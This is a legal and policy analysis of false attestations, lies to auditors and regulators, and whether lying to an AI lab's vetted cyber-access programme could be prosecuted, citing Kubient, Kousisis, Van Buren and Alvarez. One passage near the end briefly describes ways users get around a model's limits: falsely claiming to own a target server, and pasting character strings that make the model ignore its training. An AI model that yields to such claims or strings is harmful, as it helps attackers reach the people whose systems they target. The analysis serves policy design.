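Steinberg and Steinberg's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) examined more than two decades of the SEC's civil enforcement and found almost no certification cases against officers of companies in the S&P 500, the index of the largest American public companies. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the study (2025), the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases between 2020 and 2024, or under five a year. It brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. In the whole period it apparently brought one case that rested only on a knowingly false certificate, and none that rested only on a negligent one. The SEC normally brings the certification claim alongside a fraud charge, usually against officers of very small companies.

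The two authors regard this as a deliberate choice to spare senior executives, but there are less damning explanations. When the SEC can prove fraud, the certification claim adds little, and when it cannot, a case about a carelessly signed certificate may not seem worth the staff time. Officers of large companies may also take the certificate seriously enough that fewer of them sign false ones. The number of cases alone cannot show whether the rule is unenforced or almost always obeyed.

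There is less evidence on what the Act changed inside companies. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Cunningham (2025) argued that its rules on internal controls had done more to increase documentation than accuracy. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, surged after 2002, declined, and then surged again. This is weak evidence either way, because companies also restate more often when someone looks harder for mistakes.

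Pozner, Mohliver and Moore had a better comparison, because some firms received a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from a key provision of the Act. After announcing that they had misstated their earnings, the exempt firms became 45 percent more likely to replace their chief executives. The researchers think that meeting the stricter standards made the other firms look respectable and so reduced the pressure on them to act. The exemption almost certainly concerned the internal-control requirements, because officers of every public company had to sign certificates from 2002. The study also measured who lost a job, not how many people lied. Still, it suggests that under any system of attestations, including one for AI, a company that has completed the paperwork may find it easier to keep the people responsible when the paperwork turns out to be wrong.

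### Lying to the auditor

The certificates go to the government and the public, while SEC Rule 13b2-2 covers what managers tell the auditor in private. A company cannot file its annual accounts without the auditor's signature. The rule bars officers and directors from making a materially false or misleading statement to the auditor in connection with a required audit or an SEC filing, or from leaving out a fact needed to keep their other statements from being misleading. The defence that succeeded in *Thompson*, that a statement was misleading but true, would therefore not work here.

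The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* widened the rule in 2003, as Sarbanes-Oxley had directed. It also forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor if they knew or should have known that their action, if successful, could make the accounts materially misleading. Because of the words "if successful", a lie can break the rule even if the auditor sees through it.

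The rule also avoids the gap in the export regulations, because a lie to an auditor violates it even if the auditor refuses to sign and the government never hears of the lie. The SEC can regulate these private conversations because federal law requires the audit.

### The tests that Kubient never ran

Kubient was a small advertising technology company in New York whose main product, Kubient Artificial Intelligence (KAI), supposedly detected fake views of online advertisements. The account below comes mainly from the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2024) against Kubient's founder, Paul Roberts, who pleaded guilty to securities fraud in a parallel criminal case. The complaint's allegations about his colleagues remain unproven.

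In late 2019 Kubient was running short of money and planned to sell shares to the public. It agreed to test KAI on two customers' data for $1.3 million, while the customers sold it data for about the same sum. They never sent any data to test, but Kubient recorded the $1.3 million as revenue. That was about 95 percent of its revenue when it went public in August 2020.

The auditor needed evidence that Kubient had done the work, so the finance chief, Joshua Weiss, asked Roberts for the test reports. Roberts told one employee to fill folders bearing the customers' names with data from other clients. He told another to write "sample" reports, supposedly for bankers, and supplied the results himself, including how much fraud KAI had found. Weiss noticed that the amount of data in the reports did not match the invoices. According to the SEC, he asked Roberts whether he should change the reports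 to match, Roberts said yes, and Weiss sent the altered versions to the auditor in March 2020.

On 22 December 2020, the day Kubient began a second share sale, an employee who had helped develop KAI opened the folders and saw that the data belonged to other customers. The employee told Grainne Coen, chair of the board's audit committee, that it might be fraud. Coen discussed it with Roberts, Weiss and the company's outside lawyers. Roberts then wrote to the customers, apologised that the test "may not" have used their data, and offered to repeat it free. They declined, saying they had received "a ton of value".

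Three months later Roberts signed the management representation letter, in which a company's managers confirm that they have told the auditor what it needs to know. He stated that the accounts followed accounting rules, that he knew of no risk of material misstatement through fraud, and that he knew of no fraud and had received no communication about a suspected one. The last statement was the easiest to disprove, because jurors who might struggle with the rules on when a company can record revenue could still decide whether somebody had told Roberts in December about a suspected fraud.

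On the same day, Roberts signed a false section 302 certificate for the annual report. The SEC listed securities fraud ahead of the lies to the auditor, its fourth claim, and the false certificates, its sixth, which fits the pattern the Steinbergs describe. His criminal conviction was also for securities fraud. A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in March 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Former CEO Of Kubient, Inc. Sentenced To Prison*. Kubient had raised about $33 million from investors and is now in bankruptcy.

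Weiss settled in July 2026 without admitting the allegations. The SEC's *Joshua A. Weiss* (2026) reports that the judgment requires him to pay $30,000, bars him from serving as an officer or director of a public company for three years, and forbids him to violate Rule 13b2-2. He also lost the right to practise as an accountant before the SEC, though he can ask for it back after a year. The SEC's lawsuit, in which Coen is the other defendant, was continuing at that point. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from SEC Fraud Charges* quotes an SEC official as saying the charges should send a signal to "gatekeepers like CFOs and audit committee members".

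The auditor asked for proof and got it from the man who had made up the tests. The customers' answer in December suggests that asking them might not have helped. Somebody who knew the product discovered the lie as soon as they opened the folders, and the auditor would probably have discovered it too by asking to see KAI process the original data. Someone checking claims about an AI system faces the same choice between reading the developer's report and running the test.

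### Security promises by government suppliers

Software suppliers to the federal government have also had to certify facts that buyers could not easily check. In September 2022, after several serious cyberattacks, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to obtain attestations that suppliers followed secure development practices. A standard form followed in March 2024. Because suppliers submitted the form to federal agencies, a knowing lie on it could fall under section 1001.

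The budget office withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In its memorandum, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), the office called the attestations "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said the policy had kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what to ask for and may still use the old form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

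Steve Lipner, who directs the software security group SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the attestation was not especially burdensome, since a company with a mature security programme would already have the evidence. His group's main complaint was that the form covered only part of the government's own list of good practices. The standard form had existed for less than two years when the process was called "unproven", so there had been little time to prove that it worked.

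Government suppliers who lie about security can be liable under the False Claims Act, a civil law. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. A contractor that bills for work while falsely claiming to meet the contract's security rules can break this law even if no hacker gets in.

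LOGZONE, a defence contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 for compliance with federal security standards, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors scored it at minus 170 in 2024, on a scale that runs down to minus 203. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* alleges that the company failed to put required controls in place on two Navy contracts from May 2021 to March 2025. LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 in a settlement that did not establish liability.

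Anthropic's applicants likewise attest to their own security controls. LOGZONE's score suggests how wrong such a statement can be when nobody has inspected the controls, whether the person filling in the form was lying or just too optimistic.

Other settlements have been larger. Another defence contractor paid $4.6 million in March 2025 over a whistleblower's allegations, which included false security scores, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026, as Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* reports. The Kubient employee who opened the folders reported his discovery to the audit committee, whose chair, the SEC says, went on to lie to the auditor. Employees of federal contractors have a financial incentive to report outside the company, because the Act lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the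 money recovered.

Promises to the public are harder to enforce. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds after hackers compromised its products, partly over a security statement on its website. The SEC relied on securities fraud law, which covers deceiving investors, because the statement was not an answer to any regulator or buyer. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let the one about the website continue. In November 2025 the SEC dropped that claim too, citing its discretion, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update*.

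Prosecutors have also brought criminal charges over a security inspection. The Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) describes the indictment of Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a Virginia contractor that ran a cloud platform for the US Army. The indictment alleges that she hid the platform's missing security controls from outside assessors in 2020 and 2021 and told others to conceal its true state during tests and demonstrations. The charges are wire fraud, major government fraud and obstructing a federal audit, which carry maximum prison sentences of 20, 10 and 5 years. The obstruction charges, which have the lowest maximum, come closest to punishing the deception of the inspectors in itself.

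## Lies to private companies under existing fraud, computer and speech law

No American statute specifically forbids lying to an AI lab. If police caught the man with the invented consultancy before he attacked the hospital, prosecutors would have to use general laws against false statements, fraud and misuse of computers. All of these cover some lies told to private companies, but whether they cover his depends on who required the lab to ask its questions, what he obtained by lying and how the prosecutors word the charge.

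### When a private form becomes a federal matter

Section 1001 applies only if the lie concerns a matter within federal jurisdiction. According to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 906*, courts have often taken this to mean a matter on which an agency has authority to act. The lie does not have to be told to an official. The manual repeats an appeals court's list of convictions for indirect lies, including some told to private bodies that receive federal funds or work under federal supervision.

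Esmail Yermian, who worked for a defence contractor, gave some false answers on a Defense Department security questionnaire. He admitted knowing the answers were false but said he had not known they would go to a federal agency. In *United States v. Yermian* (1984, FindLaw's copy), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew where they would go. His employer gave him the form and collected it, but the Defense Department wanted the answers to decide on his security clearance.

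Federal money does not have the same effect, at least in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the states covered by the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. That court's *United States v. Blankenship* (2004) concerned work on a Florida motorway. The federal transport department gave the state grants on condition that at least 12 percent of the money went to small firms owned by women or members of minorities. The state's main contractor, Granite Construction, hired one such firm, H.J. Trucking, which had no employees and never owned more than one dump truck. Its owner, Howard Glover, let another company do the hauling under his firm's name for a monthly payment. Glover and the other company gave Granite leases and wage records that made the arrangement look genuine, and a jury convicted Glover of making false statements.

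The appeals court reversed most of those convictions. The federal department dealt only with the state of Florida and could not give orders to Granite or its subcontractors, so it had no authority over what Glover told Granite. Judge Gerald Tjoflat said that if jurisdiction followed federal money, a worker who padded his résumé to get a job on the road project would be a federal felon, and so might someone who gave a false address to get a card from a federally subsidised town library.

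The decision is less secure than it sounds. Tjoflat relied on a 1944 case about a shipyard worker's false time sheets because the court must follow its earliest precedent, but he acknowledged that some of the court's later rulings pointed the other way. In *United States v. Bazantes* (2020), the same court, the Eleventh Circuit, upheld convictions over false payroll forms from a subcontractor two levels below the main contractor. But that project was a building for a federal agency, and the forms went to the agency.

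Timing can matter too. Tjoflat discussed a case from another appeals court about a loan broker who falsely certified to private banks that she had met her borrowers face to face. That court upheld her conviction but thought the matter was not yet federal when the banks received her papers, because the housing department could not act on a loan until the banks sent it the application.

Section 1001 probably does not cover a lie on an application to Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetting programme. The labs wrote the questions for their own purposes and decide whom to admit, so the application is more like Glover's wage records than Yermian's questionnaire. Under *Blankenship*, a lab's contracts with federal agencies would not change this conclusion.

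A regulation might make section 1001 cover some lies to private companies. If the Commerce Department had finished its 2024 draft regulation on cloud customers, a foreign customer's lie to a provider would have been much closer to the payroll forms in *Bazantes*. Congress could therefore bring some lies told to labs under section 1001 without creating a new crime, by requiring labs to ask particular questions and giving an agency power to act on the answers.

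### Buyers who paid in full and lied about the destination

The wire fraud statute, section 1343 of Title 18, covers anyone who uses electronic communications in a scheme to obtain "money or property" by false pretences, whether or not the government is involved. The scheme does not have to succeed, and the penalty is up to 20 years in prison. The statute is hard to apply when a customer lies about himself but pays the full price, because it is unclear what the company has lost.

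Courts gave opposite answers in two smuggling cases in the early 1990s. During the Falklands War of 1982, Solomon Schwartz and his partners sold about $7 million worth of night-vision goggles for use by the Argentine military. The main manufacturer, Litton Industries, would not supply the goggles until the partners named their customer and gave assurances about export licences. They named Texas Armaments Advisors, an inactive shell company that Schwartz controlled with a partner, and produced a financial statement showing that it owed them $1 million. Couriers then smuggled the goggles to Argentina on commercial flights. British forces recovered several, and the serial numbers on seven matched Litton's records.

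*United States v. Berg* (1989), the trial court ruling from the Eastern District of New York, describes the fraud charge as smugglers obtaining goggles from Litton by falsely claiming that they would get proper export licences before exporting them. In *United States v. Schwartz* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld that conviction even though Litton had been paid, because the lie concerned an essential part of what Litton had bargained for. The court reversed other fraud convictions over export licences obtained from the State Department. It held that an unissued licence is a regulatory instrument, not government property.

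Werner Bruchhausen spent more than ten years buying American technology for the Soviet bloc. His agents assured manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States, and at least one company refused to sell without a certificate saying so. A judge convicted him of 15 counts of wire fraud and sentenced him to 15 years. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, threw out the convictions in *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992). The manufacturers had received the full price, so they had lost only control over where the goods went after the sale, and the court did not regard that control as property.

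Judge Ferdinand Fernandez agreed with the result but not with this reasoning. He wrote that ownership includes the right to refuse to sell, even to someone who offers a fair price. In his view, a buyer who lies to get around the owner's conditions cheats the owner just as a buyer who pays with a bad cheque does. Fernandez voted to reverse only because the trial had mixed this theory, which he considered sound, with unsound ones.

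### What the Supreme Court changed

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected one of the unsound theories in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023). A developer had helped to rig the bidding for construction work in upstate New York. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the organisation awarding the contracts of information it needed to decide how to spend its money. The Court held that such information is not property under the fraud statutes. Bruchhausen had been indicted on nearly the same theory, that he had defrauded the manufacturers of their "right to make business decisions based on truthful information".

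Two years later, in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court approved a theory close to the one Fernandez had preferred. A painting contractor had won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania required bidders to give part of the work to a disadvantaged business. Stamatios Kousisis, the project manager, promised to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from one, then used it only to pass invoices back and forth for a small fee. The state was satisfied with the painting, and the contractor made a gross profit of more than $20 million. SCOTUSblog reports that Kousisis received a 70-month sentence.

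He argued that the state had lost nothing, since it had paid for good work and got it. All nine justices voted to uphold the conviction. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the Court that the statute covers schemes to "obtain" money or property and does not mention loss. Someone who buys a sculpture has obtained it even if she paid what it was worth. Barrett also cited an 1840 Maine case in which a man traded away a horse by pretending it was a particular horse called "the Charley". He was guilty even if the horse he traded was just as good.

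Barrett listed *Bruchhausen* among the appeals court decisions that took the losing side. Part of its reasoning may survive, because a manufacturer's wish to control its goods after a sale still does not look like property. But a prosecutor would now argue that Bruchhausen obtained the equipment itself by lying. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) suggests that the outcome of such cases may depend more on how prosecutors frame the charge and how the judge instructs the jury than on differences in what the defendants did.

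The new rule still does not cover lies told only to obtain permission. Tricking the government into issuing a licence is not wire fraud, because the licence is not the government's property. If a smuggler deceives both a chip manufacturer and the Bureau of Industry and Security, prosecutors could therefore charge fraud for the lie to the manufacturer, but would need the export offences or section 1001 for the lie to the Bureau.

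### Does a paying AI user commit wire fraud?

Under *Kousisis*, prosecutors have a plausible wire fraud case against an applicant who lies to get into a lab's vetted programme, even if he pays his bill, because the statute does not require a loss. He lied over the internet to induce the company into a transaction, and the company gave him the use of expensive computers and a model that it withholds from the public. It would have refused if he had told the truth.

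Prosecutors have already won fraud convictions for similar lies about identity and purpose. In 2021, Charles Parks obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine cryptocurrency. He opened accounts under various names and companies, and told one provider that he was building an online training business for 10,000 students. According to the Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison* (2025), neither the business nor the students existed. Parks received a year and a day in prison. In another case, a man ordered biochemical products by claiming to work with a Florida university's laboratory. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Prompt Cooperation Spares Company from Prosecution in Case Involving Illegal Exports*, he gained over $4.9 million in discounts and other benefits. He and an accomplice pleaded guilty to conspiring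 to commit wire fraud.

These cases are easier than the paying AI user's, because Parks did not pay and the biochemical buyer paid too little. The AI user's lawyer could argue, among other things, that the lab sold a service and gave up no property. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), which concerned the politically motivated closure of lanes to a New Jersey bridge, the Supreme Court accepted that fraud can target employees' paid time, which suggests that it can also target computing time. But the Court overturned the convictions because the cost of that time was only a by-product of a scheme to cause traffic jams. The AI user could likewise argue that he wanted an exploit and that the lab's computing time was incidental.

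The prosecution would answer that the exploit came from the lab's model, so using the model was what he wanted. It might also rely on the Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), which held that a newspaper's confidential business information is property. That argument works better against people who open accounts to copy an AI model than against a user who wants help with one attack.

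The lie must also be material, but the Court did not decide how important it has to be. Under the looser test, a lie is material if a reasonable company would attach importance to the fact. Under a stricter test, which the government proposed, the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. Cooke, in *Federal fraud after Kousisis*, doubts that the government will retreat from the stricter test, and expects the closer cases to depend on how courts define what the parties were bargaining over.

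A false name on an ordinary subscription probably fails the stricter test. The company sells a set amount of use for a monthly fee and may care little who is paying. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a separate opinion in *Kousisis* that if people are widely known to ignore a contract term, that suggests the term isn't material. A lab that knew of thousands of false names and kept collecting the fees would weaken any later prosecution. Vetted access is different, because the programme exists to check who the customer is and what the work is for.

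Justice Neil Gorsuch would have required an injury, meaning that the victim did not get what it was promised. He imagined a babysitter who hides an old burglary conviction, does excellent work and is guilty of wire fraud under the majority's reasoning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also objected to the majority's discussion of people who deliver exactly what they promised but lie in other ways to get the deal. A real penetration tester who invents a few years of experience to pass a lab's vetting, then uses the model only on clients' systems, is in a similar position to the babysitter. The hospital hacker would lose even under Gorsuch's rule if he had promised to test only systems he had permission to test, because the lab did not get a customer who kept that promise.

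Wire fraud probably covers the hacker who lied his way into a vetted programme, though no appeals court appears to have decided such a case. But the offence is a poor basis for ordinary enforcement. It was not written with AI access in mind, and its maximum sentence is very high for a lie on an application. A defendant could also dispute at trial whether the access was property and whether the lie was material.

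### False profiles and computer-access law

The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who use a computer "without authorization" or who exceed the access they have been given. A lab could argue that its terms authorise only customers who tell the truth, so anyone who lies on the form is using its computers without authorization. Prosecutors tried this argument against a user of a social network.

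In 2006 Lori Drew of Missouri helped set up a MySpace profile for a fictional boy. Megan Meier, a 13-year-old neighbour, received messages from the profile and killed herself after the supposed boy turned on her. Missouri prosecutors found no state law under which to charge Drew. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged her with unauthorised access because the site's terms required users to give truthful registration details. The jury acquitted her of the felony charges and convicted her of misdemeanours.

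Judge George Wu set aside the verdict in *United States v. Drew* (2009). He accepted that breaking a website's terms might make access unauthorised in some sense, but held that basing a criminal conviction on that alone would make the statute unconstitutionally vague. He reasoned that ordinary people do not expect a breach of contract to be a crime, and that websites can write whatever terms they like and change them at will. Under the government's theory, someone who lied about their height on a dating site could be a criminal, and so could Megan, who was below MySpace's minimum age of 14.

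The Supreme Court narrowed the statute further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a number plate in return for money, as part of an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the statute covers only people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Barrett, who also wrote this opinion, described the question as whether the gates are "up or down". She warned that the government's reading could make it a crime to use a false name on Facebook.

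This helps the user who is honest at sign-up and misuses the model later, since he resembles Van Buren. The effect on a user who got in only by lying is less clear. The Court expressly left open whether the gates can be contracts and policies, or only technical barriers such as passwords. A lab could argue that its gate was down for unverified users and that the user got through it with a false identity. The user could argue that the lab reviewed his application and raised the gate itself.

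Older trespass law offers some guidance. In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), a case about emails obtained with an improper subpoena, the Ninth Circuit wrote that permission does not count if the deception concerned the essential nature of the access. A restaurant critic who hides her profession still has permission to be in the restaurant, but a man who poses as a meter reader does not have permission to be in the house. Someone who gives a false identity to a programme that exists to verify identities seems closer to the meter reader, but a court after *Van Buren* might not accept the comparison.

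The Act's fraud provision is another obstacle because it excludes cases in which the defendant obtained only the use of a computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. A user who pays $200 a month for a subscription would fall below that limit if his use were valued at the subscription price, although prosecutors could argue that a working exploit is a separate thing of value.

A company has a stronger case against someone it has already banned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a site's terms does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that a firm violated it by continuing to use Facebook's computers after receiving a letter telling it to stop. On that reasoning, someone who returns under a different name after a lab has banned them by name is at greater legal risk than someone who lied the first time. A lab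 can create evidence for this argument with little effort by notifying people in writing when it bans them.

### The constitutional protection of some lies

Congress could settle these doubts with a new offence, but the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a water board in California, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, America's highest military decoration. A federal law made this a crime, but the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

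No single opinion had a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, objected that the law covered lies told to anyone, anywhere, for any reason. He accepted that the government may punish lies told to "secure moneys or other valuable considerations, say offers of employment". Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Kagan, applied a less demanding test but noted that laws against lying usually require specific harm or a likelihood of it. Both opinions treated section 1001 as valid. Congress then passed a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

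Lying to gain access falls somewhere between the false boast in United States v. Alvarez and fraud. The best evidence on how courts treat it comes from cases on laws that farming states passed against undercover activists who lie to get onto farms and film the treatment of animals.

| Law | Lie it punished | Outcome on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2014 | Entering a farm by misrepresentation | Struck down in 2018 |
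| Idaho, 2014 | Getting a farm job by misrepresentation, intending to injure the business | Upheld in 2018 |
| Iowa, 2012 | Getting access to a farm by false pretences | Upheld in 2021 |
| Iowa, 2012 | Lying on a farm job application, intending to do something the owner had not authorised | Struck down in 2021 |
| Kansas, 1990 | Entering a farm to film by deception, intending to damage the business | Struck down in 2021 |
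| Iowa, 2019 | Deceiving a farm about something that would reasonably lead it to refuse entry or a job, intending harm | Upheld in 2024 |

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether lying to get onto a farm causes harm. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a person who does this may gain nothing valuable and do no harm, so Idaho was punishing the lie itself. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (2021), the Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa, answered that entering without valid permission is a trespass, which the law has long treated as a harm even when the owner can recover only token damages.

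Courts reached different results on lies told to get jobs because the laws were different. Idaho's provision required an intention to injure the business, and Kennedy had named offers of employment as something the government could protect. Iowa's provision did not require the lie to matter to the employer, so, as the Eighth Circuit pointed out, an applicant could commit the offence by exaggerating her exercise routine. Iowa's 2019 law fixed this by requiring the lie to be about something that would reasonably lead the employer to refuse the applicant, and the same court upheld it.

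Requiring an intent to do damage may not make a law safer from constitutional challenge. The Tenth Circuit concluded in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Kelly* (2021) that Kansas was punishing people for their viewpoint, because its law covered someone who lied in order to expose a farm but not someone who lied in order to praise it. One of the harms farmers feared was bad publicity from true reports.

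AI labs also have critics among journalists and academic researchers, who sometimes use false details to see how a company treats an ordinary customer. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to create fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington whether this would be a crime. The judge held that breaking the sites' terms with such profiles would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A broad new offence of lying to an AI company would put such researchers at risk again.

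### What a valid offence would contain

The cases suggest that the offence should be narrower than "obtaining access to an AI model by deception". In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic, that wording would face the objection that defeated Idaho's entry provision. The labs would argue that access to a restricted model is worth more than entry to a farm. They would probably be right, but a careful drafter would not leave the question to a court.

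The offence could apply to someone who knowingly gives a materially false answer to a listed question in order to obtain a restricted capability. Each part deals with a problem from an earlier case:

- **Knowingly.** This protects applicants who make mistakes, as section 1001 does.
- **Materially false.** The lie should concern a fact that could lead the lab to refuse. Iowa's first job provision failed without this.
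- **A listed question.** The statute or a regulation would name the subjects, such as the applicant's identity and permission to test a system. This gives people the notice that Wu found missing in *Drew*, and a lab could not create new crimes by editing its terms.
- **A restricted capability.** Limiting the offence to specified dangerous capabilities ties it to a serious public interest and gives the liar something of value, which Kennedy's opinion requires. It would leave false names on ordinary chatbot accounts alone.

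Requiring intent to cause harm would also help if the statute specified the harm, such as breaking into a computer or passing access to a barred person. Requiring intent to "damage the lab" would raise the Kansas problem, because it would cover a researcher who publishes embarrassing results. But the more prosecutors must prove about an applicant's purpose, the harder the offence becomes to use. Congress could leave purpose out of the basic offence and allow a longer sentence when a harmful purpose is proved.

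A court would also ask whether the government could achieve its aim without punishing speech. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy suggested that an online database of medal winners would expose most false claims. Defendants could similarly argue that a lab that accepted a typed name could have checked a passport. That argument is weak for facts that no database contains, such as what the applicant plans to do with the model, and the case for a criminal penalty is strongest for lies about those facts.

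The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to narrow the fraud statutes after *Kousisis*, including a strict materiality requirement, a minimum transaction value and a list of the kinds of lie the statutes cover. The materiality requirement and the list would suit an AI offence well, but a minimum value would not, since a few dollars' worth of access to a powerful model may be enough to do great harm.

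### Lying to a machine

Software often receives the application before any person does, and sometimes no person sees it. The older English deception offences required someone to be deceived, and courts doubted that a machine could be. Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006 removed this problem by treating a representation as made if someone submits it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". A sign-up form clearly qualifies. An AI model also fits the wording, although Parliament was thinking of devices such as card readers.

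The Act's intent requirement is harder to meet, because section 5 limits the gain or loss the liar must intend to money or other property. An English court held in *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a case about a student who took an examination paper to read it, that confidential information is not property that a person can steal. If courts took the same view of a model's answers, someone who lied to obtain them out of curiosity would commit no fraud. A hacker who planned to demand a ransom would intend a gain in money, but he would also have to intend to make that gain by telling the lie, and his lawyer would argue that the ransom was to come from the later attack.

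The United States has no general equivalent of section 2(5) and may not need one. Wire fraud law punishes the scheme, so prosecutors do not have to show that any person relied on the lie, and section 1001 covers false statements on forms that nobody reads. When a company sets up a form to reject applicants without a verified employer, the software applies a decision the company has already made, so the company is still the victim of a lie on the form.

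An American court has also accepted that a person can deceive a computer. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a hacker obtained a company's earnings figures before their release and traded on them. The SEC had to show that the hacking was "deceptive" under securities law. The Second Circuit wrote that misrepresenting one's identity to get into a computer and steal information is plainly deceptive. It was less sure about exploiting a weakness in the code, which might only be theft, and sent the case back to the trial court to decide what the hacker had done.

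That distinction matters for chatbots, because users get around a model's limits in both ways. One user types that he is a security engineer and owns the server he wants to attack. Another pastes in a string of odd characters that makes the model ignore its training. Only the first has made a statement that can be true or false. The second resembles the defendant in *Williams v. United States* (1982), who deposited cheques that his accounts could not cover. The Supreme Court held that he had not made a false statement to a bank, because a cheque directs a bank to pay and asserts no fact. The *Blankenship* court used the same reasoning to hold that Glover's sham leases, as contracts, were not false. Punishing the second user would require a different kind of offence, closer to hacking.

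Even the first user would be hard to convict. People often invent characters and situations when they talk to a chatbot, and a novelist who writes "I am a burglar" is not trying to mislead the company. Nobody asked the user a fixed question, so he had no warning that what he said would decide what he received. Prosecutors could try to prove materiality by giving the same model the request with and without the false claim and comparing the answers. If the model helped in both cases, the lie would look unimportant, though a test like section 1001's would require only that the claim could have made a difference.

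Labs could avoid much of this uncertainty. When a conversation reaches a restricted subject, the software could stop and send the user to a short form that warns against false answers and asks whether he has permission to test the system. If he lied, he would be giving a false answer to a specific question, and the company would plainly have relied on that answer.

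## False accounts and false credentials at AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic already put fixed questions to some of their customers. Someone who only wants help with an essay can usually open an account without proving anything about themselves. The questions start when a customer wants something that could also help an attacker, and the labs ask for more evidence as the capabilities get more dangerous. By late 2026 both companies could check identities fairly well and employers less well, but they relied almost entirely on customers' word about what they intended to do.

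### What ordinary customers have to prove

All customers accept terms of use that limit who may have an account and what they may do with it. Anthropic, for example, does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A Chinese company that wants an account therefore has to hide its location or ownership, or pay a reseller to do so.

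Both labs have also begun to ask some users for proof of identity. TechRadar reported that Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and users may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, a contractor, keeps the images, but Anthropic can view them, for instance to decide an appeal, and discloses verification data when legal process requires it. The images could therefore help prosecutors show who submitted a false application.

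OpenAI has similar rules for customers who want certain models or features, according to its *API Organization Verification*, and it lets each person verify only one account or organisation. If a lab applied that limit to every account, a network of 20,000 false accounts would need documents from 20,000 different people, but neither lab does this. OpenAI asks ordinary users for identification only occasionally, though it makes no exceptions for those it asks, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

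A company has to give OpenAI its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official business or tax records, and may ask for evidence that the person filling in the form is authorized to act for the company.

### Applying for trusted access

The labs' programmes for vetted customers are known as trusted access. In computer security, Anthropic has offered three levels since October 2026, and OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak.

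| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | An identity or business check and a description of the work; organisations also attest to their login security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also proof of a security programme or of testing credentials; in-house teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test |
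| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Also proof of authority to test critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | An identity or business check and an account of the defensive work; individuals also need a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A separate approval with stronger verification |

The lower levels are for people who defend systems, for example by confirming that a reported weakness is real. Red Team Access and Daybreak Red also cover writing exploits and attacking a network with its owner's permission. Neither lab currently lets individuals, whose work is hardest to check, apply for these two levels.

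OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* requires the customer to guarantee that everything on the form is "true and correct in all respects" and to report material changes for as long as it uses the programme. Giving a false or misleading answer, or failing to report a change, is a material breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents, or go to court. If somebody misuses the customer's credentials, the customer must also cover what OpenAI has to pay third parties, and the usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. That clause might deter a real business such as a hospital chain, but it would not deter someone who applied in the name of a fake company.

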